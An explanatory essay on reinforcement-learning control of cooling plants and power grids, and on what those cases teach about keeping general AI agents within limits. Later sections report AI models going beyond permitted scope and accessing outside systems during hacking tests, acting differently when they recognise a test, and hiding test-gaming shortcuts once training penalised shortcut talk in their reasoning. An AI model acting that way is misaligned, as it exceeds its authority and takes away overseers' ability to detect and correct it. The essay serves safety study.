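The story doesn't quite fit Google's published objective, which was to minimise PUE, the ratio of total energy to computing energy. With the whole data centre off, both would be zero and PUE would be undefined. Switching off only the cooling, though, would lower PUE. A hypothetical site that uses 100 units of energy for computing, 4 for cooling and 3 for other overhead has a PUE of 1.07. Without cooling, its PUE would be 1.03 until the servers overheated. An early version may have minimised total energy, or the story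 may have simplified some advice about the cooling equipment. Either way, the objective left out the engineers' assumption that the servers had to keep working. The 2016 system's temperature and pressure predictions supplied that condition.

Anyone reading such extreme advice would reject it at once, but subtler cases are harder to catch. Wong and colleagues saw one agent switching chillers every five minutes. It scored higher than the better-behaved agent, so nobody could have found the fault without looking at what the machines were doing.

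### Sensors that drift and connections that drop

Jim Gao told Sequoia Capital that he could list "a hundred different ways" for data from critical cooling systems to break. Some of these faults, like the 2°F difference at BCOOLER's plant, produce plausible readings that a check for impossible values would miss.

Detecting slow faults also requires old records. Gao says that many customers keep their data for only 90 days, six months or a year, and use it mainly to investigate after something has gone wrong. Suppose a thermometer drifts by 0.1°F a month. Over 90 days it drifts 0.3°F, which an engineer could easily mistake for noise, but over two years it drifts 2.4°F. If a site deletes its records after 90 days, its engineers can't see the longer trend, and an agent that retrains on recent data may adapt to the faulty readings.

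Communication faults are easier to notice and seem to be common. In *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024), Wang and Dong ran RL and two kinds of predictive control in a real test building for more than five months. All three kept indoor conditions acceptable, and most control failures came from the application programming interfaces (APIs) that programs use to exchange readings and commands.

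One of the predictive controllers divided the work between a room-level and a system-level controller, and gaps in the information passed between them made its decisions worse. RL and the other predictive controller did not have this problem, but the divided controller still saved the most energy.

The RL trial in the Indiana house lost about seven days to failures in data services and measuring equipment. Mulayim and colleagues had chosen to send setpoints over the internet because most smart thermostats accept them without changes that could void the warranty. This also left the manufacturer's controller running the heat pump. But with this approach, the agent's decisions have to pass through more software before they reach the machine, and any part of it can fail.

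Mulayim and colleagues recommend that future controllers discard a training example whenever the action taken differs from the one the agent chose. This would not stop the house from staying at the old setpoint until the connection works again, and it could create a new gap in the data. If mismatches happen mostly on the coldest days, the agent would learn little about cold weather.

### How trained grid agents fail

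Researchers usually report a grid agent's score, and sometimes how long it kept the grid running, but rarely why it failed. In *Fault Detection for agents on power grid topology optimization*, Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues (2024) examined failures on the 118-substation grid from the 2022 L2RPN competition. They ran three agents through 1,662 week-long scenarios, ten times each with different random events.

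The first agent did nothing. The second, an RL agent descended from Huawei's 2020 competition agent, rearranged substations when a line reached 95% of its limit. The third was the same agent, but it also searched for better arrangements of the whole grid when the most heavily loaded line was at 85 to 95% of its limit. The first agent failed in 99% of runs, the second in 70% and the third in 69%.

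The team compared the grid just before each failure with its state at the start of the scenario. A clustering algorithm then sorted the failures into five groups:

| Grid just before failure | Do nothing | RL agent | RL agent with extra search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many substations changed | 1,573 | 7,191 | 6,676 |
| Demand lower than at the start | 4,345 | 2,239 | 2,508 |
| Several lines disconnected | 9,225 | 1,360 | 1,424 |
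| Much more power on the lines | 1,153 | 784 | 752 |
| Much higher generator output | 178 | 121 | 106 |
| All failures | 16,474 | 11,695 | 11,466 |

The trained agents had about 85% fewer failures in the group with several disconnected lines than a baseline that did nothing. Most of the agents' failures fell into the group with many changed substations, where grids collapsed with fewer visible signs of trouble. Just before these failures, on average, 5.5 substations had changed, fewer than one line was out, and the busiest line was at 103% of its limit. In the disconnected-lines group, an average of 3.9 lines were out and the busiest line was at 143%.

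The changes may have left those grids less able to survive the next lost line, as happens when an agent splits a substation's busbars. But these runs also lasted longest, with a median of 41 hours, so the agents had more time to make changes. The failures are grouped by the grid's condition rather than by cause, so the groups can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. Even the do-nothing agent, which never rearranges a substation, had 1,573 failures in this group.

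Increases in the generator group can also be misleading, because every scenario starts at night, when some generators produce almost nothing. If a solar farm's output rises from 0.1 megawatts at midnight to 60 megawatts at noon, it counts as a 600-fold increase, even though that rise is normal.

#### A line that no agent could afford to lose

The competition's opponent program often disconnected one particular line in the simulated grid, which caused 4,057 of the failures, or about 10%. The one generator that could still supply the area then had to send its power over a few other lines, which all overloaded, and the grid collapsed in under 15 minutes. The agents could not reduce demand, so they could not prevent the collapse once the line was disconnected.

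Lehna and colleagues call this a design error and suggest that future versions of the simulator could let agents disconnect some customers. They also recommend that agents give top priority to keeping this line from overloading, but that would not help when the opponent disconnects the line. A real grid in this condition would already break the N-1 rule, and its operators would have to act before the line failed.

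The flaw also affects research, because an agent receives the same penalty for this failure however well it has acted. This adds noise to its training and makes good and bad agents look more alike. This simulator was too harsh. An error that makes a simulator too lenient, which is the risk in Meta's method, is harder to catch because it raises the agent's score, so researchers have less reason to look for it.

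### Whether a failure can be predicted in time

Lehna and colleagues also trained five models to predict whether the grid would survive or was 25, 15 or 5 minutes from collapse. The best was LightGBM, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. It predicted the correct one of these four outcomes 82% of the time, and was right about survival or failure 87% of the time. It predicted survival or failure equally well in separate scenarios from the competition's validation set, so it had not just memorised its training data.

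The model's early warnings were much less certain. Five minutes before a collapse, it gave the right answer an average probability of 81%. At 25 minutes, it still gave survival a 38% probability. This makes sense, because the grid can look safe until the opponent disconnects an important line. The 2021 L2RPN competition counted only alarms between 10 and 60 minutes before a blackout, so the model's most confident predictions would have come too late to count.

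Some of the model's accuracy also came from overloads that operators can already see on their displays. Of the 30 most useful inputs, 16 were counts of how long a particular line had been overloaded, so the model was partly detecting failures that had already begun.

False alarms could be a bigger problem in a control room than in this test, where half the grid states were safe. Suppose a model correctly flags 60% of dangerous states and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. With 100 of each, it raises 70 alarms, of which 60 are correct. With 1,000 safe states for each dangerous one, it raises about 167 false alarms for each correct one. The real share of false alarms might be lower, because the safe states in the test were heavily loaded and quiet hours should be easier to classify.

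Lehna and colleagues suggest also using the predictions to decide when an agent should act, instead of waiting until loading reaches a fixed level such as 95%. A false alarm would then prompt the agent to check its options without interrupting a person. It could still lead to unnecessary switching, so the agent would need a good reason to make each change rather than do nothing.

### Attacks on equipment and on measurements

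An attacker could disconnect equipment or change the readings the agent receives. After a line goes out, the agent can still see the true state of the grid and look for a remedy, but with false readings it may respond sensibly to a situation that doesn't exist.

*Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training* (2021) trains a grid-control agent against a second RL agent that disconnects power lines. The attacker learns which lines to disconnect by observing the effects of its attacks, so it can become a harder opponent than one that picks lines at random. The late-2020 L2RPN results suggest that training with attacks helps, but they don't isolate its effect.

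*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) proposes separate measures of how far an agent's performance falls when its inputs are altered and how well it recovers. The study used the 14-substation grid and compared an agent's rewards with and without a program that disturbed it. In an invented example, an undisturbed agent earns 10 points in each of five steps, and a disturbed one earns 10, 6, 7, 9 and 11. The largest loss in a single step is 4 points. The disturbed agent loses 8 points over the middle three steps and regains 1 in the last, so its total loss is 7.

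The trained agent's total loss was fairly small, although the gap widened noticeably for about a day of simulated time. A small total is only partly reassuring, because a few bad steps at the wrong moment on a power grid can start a cascading failure that later good performance can't undo.

Attackers might also change electricity demand without direct control of the equipment, by feeding false observations to the agent that controls it. *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) concerns attacks of this kind.

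Training an agent to cope with lost lines doesn't necessarily protect it from false readings. One defence is to check that the readings are physically consistent. If two lines bring 100 and 50 megawatts into a substation and its two loads take 85 and 65, the totals match. If someone changes the first reading to 80, the substation appears to deliver 20 megawatts more than it receives, and software can reject the data. But an attacker might pass this check by changing several readings together.

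Action constraints still work when the readings are false, because they limit the command itself. A rule that keeps a chiller's setpoint between 40 and 52°F still limits what the agent can do, whereas a rule about future water temperature fails if the temperature readings are wrong. Similarly, the separate local checks that Gamble and Gao describe at Google protect best against false data when they limit commands directly or use sensors that the attacker hasn't reached.

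### Accidents and near misses

The live systems described so far have exceeded limits, handed back control unexpectedly and left a house too cold for its occupants. Their developers don't report that RL caused a blackout, wrecked a chiller or overheated a server room. The absence of such reports is encouraging but weak evidence of safety.

Few field tests have used RL, and many were short, so a rare accident has had little chance to occur. Suppose ten plants each ran for two years without an accident. If accidents happen at random and at a steady rate, that record would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with one accident every seven years at each plant.

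Most of these agents also worked within narrow limits, with a fallback controller ready to take over. Their record reflects how the agents, limits and fallback controllers performed together, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if an operator widened the limits or gave the agent direct control of more machines.

Operators generally have no duty to publish near misses, and companies have more reason to publish savings. Gao, for example, cites a 16% energy saving from Phaidra's first trial at a chiller plant owned by the drug company Merck. But neither Google's 2018 announcement nor the BCOOLER paper reports how many times control returned to the old rules.

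The published report of an accident involving RL might not mention RL. If an API fails and a room overheats before the fallback controller takes over, an investigator could reasonably record a network fault. Two plants could also both truthfully report no accidents even if, over 1,000 hours, one had a single emergency hand-back to the fallback controller and the other had 50. To judge such systems, outsiders would need the number of hours RL was in control, every hand-back and override, and the reason for each.

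## Which lessons carry over to more general AI systems

An AI agent that writes code or operates a computer can do far more than a cooling controller, but it meets some of the same obstacles once somebody connects it to a working system. Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019), in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, list nine of them:

1. learning from an old controller's records;
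2. learning on the real system from few examples;
3. large numbers of measurements and controls;
4. safety limits that the agent should rarely or never break;
5. conditions that are hidden or change over time;
6. goals that are unclear, conflicting or sensitive to risk;
7. operators who want explanations;
8. decisions in real time;
9. long or unknown delays in equipment, sensors or rewards.

Mankowitz later worked on BCOOLER, whose team met several of these problems. In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues simulated these challenges and tested leading algorithms against them.

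Suppose an online shop gives a general AI agent access to its code and servers and asks it to make the checkout page load faster. The shortage of data mostly disappears, because the shop can let the agent experiment on a copy of its software, which nobody could do with a chiller plant. Safety limits, hidden conditions and unclear goals are still problems. Delays in feedback may be worse, since a security hole can go unnoticed for months, while a bad pump setting usually shows up within minutes.

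None of the nine challenges concerns an agent that could rewrite its own limits or mislead the people checking it, and a chiller controller can do neither.

### The conditions that made cooling manageable

| Condition | Chiller plant | Checkout agent |
|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | 12 settings | Any code or command its permissions allow |
| Limits written as inequalities | Most of them | Some, such as a load time under two seconds |
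| Time to react | Five minutes between decisions | Often seconds between commands |
| Reversible effects | Mostly, apart from wear and damage | Code changes, but not leaked data or sent emails |
| Measurable goal | Energy use | Load time, which omits most of what the shop wants |
| Working fallback controller | The old rules | The previous page, if it still fits the database |

The difference in the first row is very large. BCOOLER could list about 100,000 combinations of settings and predict the result of each. There are roughly $10^{99}$ possible 50-character commands, so no program can work through them all. Restricting the agent to a few approved tools helps less than it seems to, because one of those tools usually runs programs that the agent writes.

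The goal is also easier to satisfy in the wrong way. The agent could speed up the checkout by removing the fraud check, much as early Google software reportedly recommended a shutdown to save energy. Engineers at the chiller plants could specify most of the requirements that the energy figure left out, but they needed 83 limits to do it.

Recent accidents show how much depends on catching errors in time and being able to reverse them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its AI models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. The test instructions described an offline simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic found one January 2026 incident only in August, after missing it in a first search of about 141,000 test records. A later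 search of about 481 million records found no further cases as serious.

These incidents show that a limit can be missing for months while everyone believes it is in place. At a chiller plant, someone checking a thermometer would probably have noticed the problem the same day. The models were doing hacking exercises without their usual safeguards, so the incidents don't indicate how often an agent would go wrong in an online shop.

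### Checks that the agent can't rewrite

The building management system at BCOOLER's plants could alter any command before it reached a machine. A check like this can be much simpler than the agent, and it doesn't depend on the agent's intentions. Similarly, a shop that lets an AI agent edit its software could use a separate program to block changes to the payment code and test every other change before it goes live.

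A program that checks a general AI agent's actions would catch less than one at a chiller plant. A chilled-water setpoint of 70°F is wrong whatever the reason, but whether deleting a file is wrong depends on what the file is for. A coding agent may also have permission to edit the tests that judge its work, whereas BCOOLER could not edit the building system's rules. The lesson therefore carries over only if the agent cannot change the checker, and even then the checker mostly catches mistakes someone has anticipated.

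An instruction is a much weaker limit than an action constraint. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute asked a model to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. A technical block on outside connections would have been closer to an action constraint.

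### Widening authority in steps

The Tsinghua team let its policy control four cooling units, then six, then all ten or eleven. Expanding control in stages like this is easier with software. The shop could first let the agent read code, then propose changes, and later release them to 1% of customers.

Cooling units are much alike, so good results from controlling four are decent evidence about controlling eleven, but a new permission for a general agent can allow an entirely new kind of action. For example, a month of good code suggestions is little evidence of how the agent would use the customer database. The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among the limitations of its safety case, since the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

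Small trials also miss rare faults in any system. If a change breaks one checkout in 1,000, a trial on 500 checkouts has about a 61% chance of missing the fault. Gradual expansion is still worth copying because it limits the damage from each mistake, but the shop should treat each new permission as a new test.

### Going back to the old system

Restoring the previous version of a web page is often easier than restarting a chiller, but it does not undo changes the agent made outside the page. If the agent reorganised the database to speed up the checkout, the old page may no longer be able to read the orders. Grid operators have a similar problem when they switch off an agent, because the lines it rearranged stay rearranged.

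At a chiller plant, the old control rules could take over the whole job from the learned controller. A general agent often has no simpler substitute, so the fallback is to stop and call a person. Stopping can itself be dangerous if the agent has moved only half of the customer records. The organisation using the agent would need to prepare by keeping backups and requiring changes that it can undo separately.

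Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that a fallback controller may take over after a learned policy breaks a limit, but argue that the design should not explicitly rely on it. This matters more for general agents, because a fallback that starts after customer data has leaked can't undo the leak.

### Acting only when confident

BCOOLER's ten networks made numerical predictions, and the agent avoided actions on which they disagreed. The shop could imitate this by running its agent ten times and accepting a change only if the runs agree.

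Ten runs of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose a piece of code looks unused because only the annual tax report needs it. All ten runs might recommend deleting it, and nobody would discover the mistake until the end of the tax year. BCOOLER's networks could share errors too, but their predictions covered only the next 15 minutes, so engineers could soon check them against sensor readings and learn how far to trust them.

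The agent's confidence is therefore most useful for predictions the shop can soon check, such as load time. It is a poor reason to allow an irreversible action, so a sensible rule would require a person to approve the deletion of records, however confident the agent seems.

### Limits nobody has written down

Working out a system's limits with the people who run it is probably the lesson that carries over best, because the difficulty comes from people's unstated knowledge rather than the algorithm. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that operators often assume safety constraints without stating them. For example, a shop's staff may all know never to change the checkout during a sale, though nobody has written it down.

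Comparing the agent's choices with ordinary practice can reveal limits that are too strict, as it did at the chiller plants. A correctly stated limit can still fail if the sensor reports in different units from the constraint, a mismatch that Luo and colleagues found. If the shop sets a limit of 2 seconds but its monitor reports 1,800 milliseconds, the software would reject a page that met the limit. If the limit were 2,000 milliseconds and the monitor reported in seconds, the software could accept a page that took half an hour.

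The main objection is the time this work takes. BCOOLER's engineers worked on one kind of task for months, while a general agent may receive a different task every hour. Some of the work can be reused, though. Luo and colleagues turned the data faults at their first site into a checklist, which made checking the second site much quicker. A company could similarly keep standing rules for payments and personal data, and save detailed discussion for unusual tasks.

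### Whether a model knows what its actions do

BCOOLER's early networks predicted energy use well, but their predictions did not depend on the proposed commands. A coding agent could have a similar fault if it learned what fast websites usually look like but not what makes the site it is working on slow.

The shop can test for this by asking the agent to predict the load time with and without a change, then measuring both on a copy. If the agent predicts the same improvement from adding a database index as from removing it, its forecasts are useless for choosing between them. This is a better test than the chiller engineers had, because the shop can measure the actual result, whereas the engineers compared most predictions with expert expectations and past records.

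However, no list of relationships covers everything a general agent can do, whereas a few dozen covered most of what mattered among BCOOLER's 12 outputs. An agent that predicts effects accurately can also make a harmful choice, such as removing the fraud check because it knows exactly how much time that would save.

### Proving limits in advance

Testing cannot cover every situation, so some researchers want mathematical proof that a controller will stay within its limits. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds such work through its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027.

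Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes one possible design with a main controller, a monitor that runs alongside it and a backup controller. This resembles the arrangement at BCOOLER's plants, but in Ammann's design the team would have to certify that the three parts together meet stated requirements.

One kind of proof uses a Lyapunov function, a number that must keep falling until the system reaches a safe state. For a simple cooling loop, let $x_t$ be the difference between the water temperature and its target, and suppose the controller removes 20% of that difference at each step:

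$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t, \qquad V(x) = x^2, \qquad V(x_{t+1}) = 0.64\,V(x_t)$$

Because $V$ always shrinks, the water approaches its target from any starting temperature. One line of algebra shows this without simulating every case. Ammann acknowledges that a full proof using hand-written formulas may not be practical for a neural network that controls a power grid. The programme aims to train other networks to find functions like $V$, which a small, trusted program could then check.

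Such a proof applies to a model of the system. If the real pump is weaker than the modelled one, the water may get too warm even though the proof is correct. The programme therefore also calls for monitors that compare incoming readings with the model. People would still have to get the requirements right, which was one of the hardest parts of the work at the chiller plants.

Energy now has a smaller place in the programme. ARIA's *Funded projects* page describes an earlier call for applications that included optimising energy networks. In May 2026 the programme made cybersecurity its initial focus, with energy among the fields it might move into later. It also moved £18 million from training AI models to building proof tools, and judged that countries were less likely to agree in time to require a verified "gatekeeper" for powerful AI.

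ARIA supports *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project at the University of Oxford's Power Systems Architecture Lab that aims to add safeguards to groups of RL agents coordinating flexible electricity use and supply near customers. The lab argues that the lack of safety guarantees keeps companies from adopting such agents. The university says the goal is to give grid operators enough confidence to use them. The project has yet to show that a verified RL controller works on a live grid.

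Proof may suit the shop's software better than it suits a chiller plant, because the proof can be about the very code that runs. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified software, including the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks on real systems such as a helicopter. The shop might prove that its checkout can't charge the same order twice, but it would struggle to write "don't mislead customers" as a formula.

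### Narrow powers and limited ability

The cooling systems were safe partly because they had narrow powers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, reached a similar-sounding conclusion about general models. Their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* assessed the danger that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to the safeguards or training. They relied on Anthropic's internal report alone.

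Restricting what a system can control is a different protection from relying on its limited ability. BCOOLER could act only through the 12 outputs it was connected to. A more capable version might exploit a faulty thermometer more skilfully, but it would still have only those outputs. A general agent with command-line access, however, can do more with the same access as it improves. A company that gave its agent broad access because last year's model couldn't find security holes would have to reconsider that access with every new model.

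Such changes can be hard to spot in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found that catastrophic risk was low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic acknowledges that relevant abilities could change suddenly as models grow. A model's limited ability can justify using it now, but doesn't show that its successors will be safe.

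### A warning signal that training can change

The second contrast concerns measurement. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run with a penalty for shortcuts, which are ways to score well without properly doing the task, such as editing a test so that it passes. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report on a small run that applied a penalty to the model's reasoning. The run was not part of any released model. During it, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused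 the change.

Suppose the run began with 100 shortcuts and the number rose by the same 26%, to 126. A supervisor who read the reasoning would have found 89 at the start and 80 at the end, which would have looked like an improvement, even though the number of shortcuts the reasoning did not mention had risen from 11 to 46.

A faulty supply thermometer could also have hidden a problem from BCOOLER's engineers, but training could not change how the thermometer worked because it was outside the agent. A model's written reasoning is part of its output, so training can change the reasoning without changing the behaviour it is supposed to reveal.

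Both cases support keeping at least one measurement out of the reward. At the plant, this could be a reference thermometer. At the shop, it could be a set of hidden tests plus a person who reviews the finished code. Google's result comes from one small run, so the percentages may not apply elsewhere, but it is still a good reason not to train a model against the signal that supervisors use to catch it misbehaving.

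### The case for ignoring the industrial examples

A sceptic could reasonably say that we can't learn much about general AI from any of this. The evidence is thin, as the best-documented commercial case consists of two three-month live experiments. Independent checks and fallback controllers were standard engineering before RL. A cooling controller can't write persuasive messages, copy itself or conceal a plan, so its good record is no evidence about a system that might.

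Differences in measurement strengthen this objection. Operators can resolve most disputes about a chiller plant with an energy meter and a thermometer. For powerful AI systems, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether they might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests.

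BCOOLER cut energy use without making comfort worse, but that is no reason to feel safer about a general agent. The difficulties are more informative, because they arose even though most conditions at the plants were unusually favourable. Experienced managers could not list every limit for a controller with 12 outputs, and good predictions hid the fact that a model was ignoring its own actions. A company that gives an agent access to its servers should expect at least as much trouble with unwritten limits, and should allow time to find them before it widens the agent's access.
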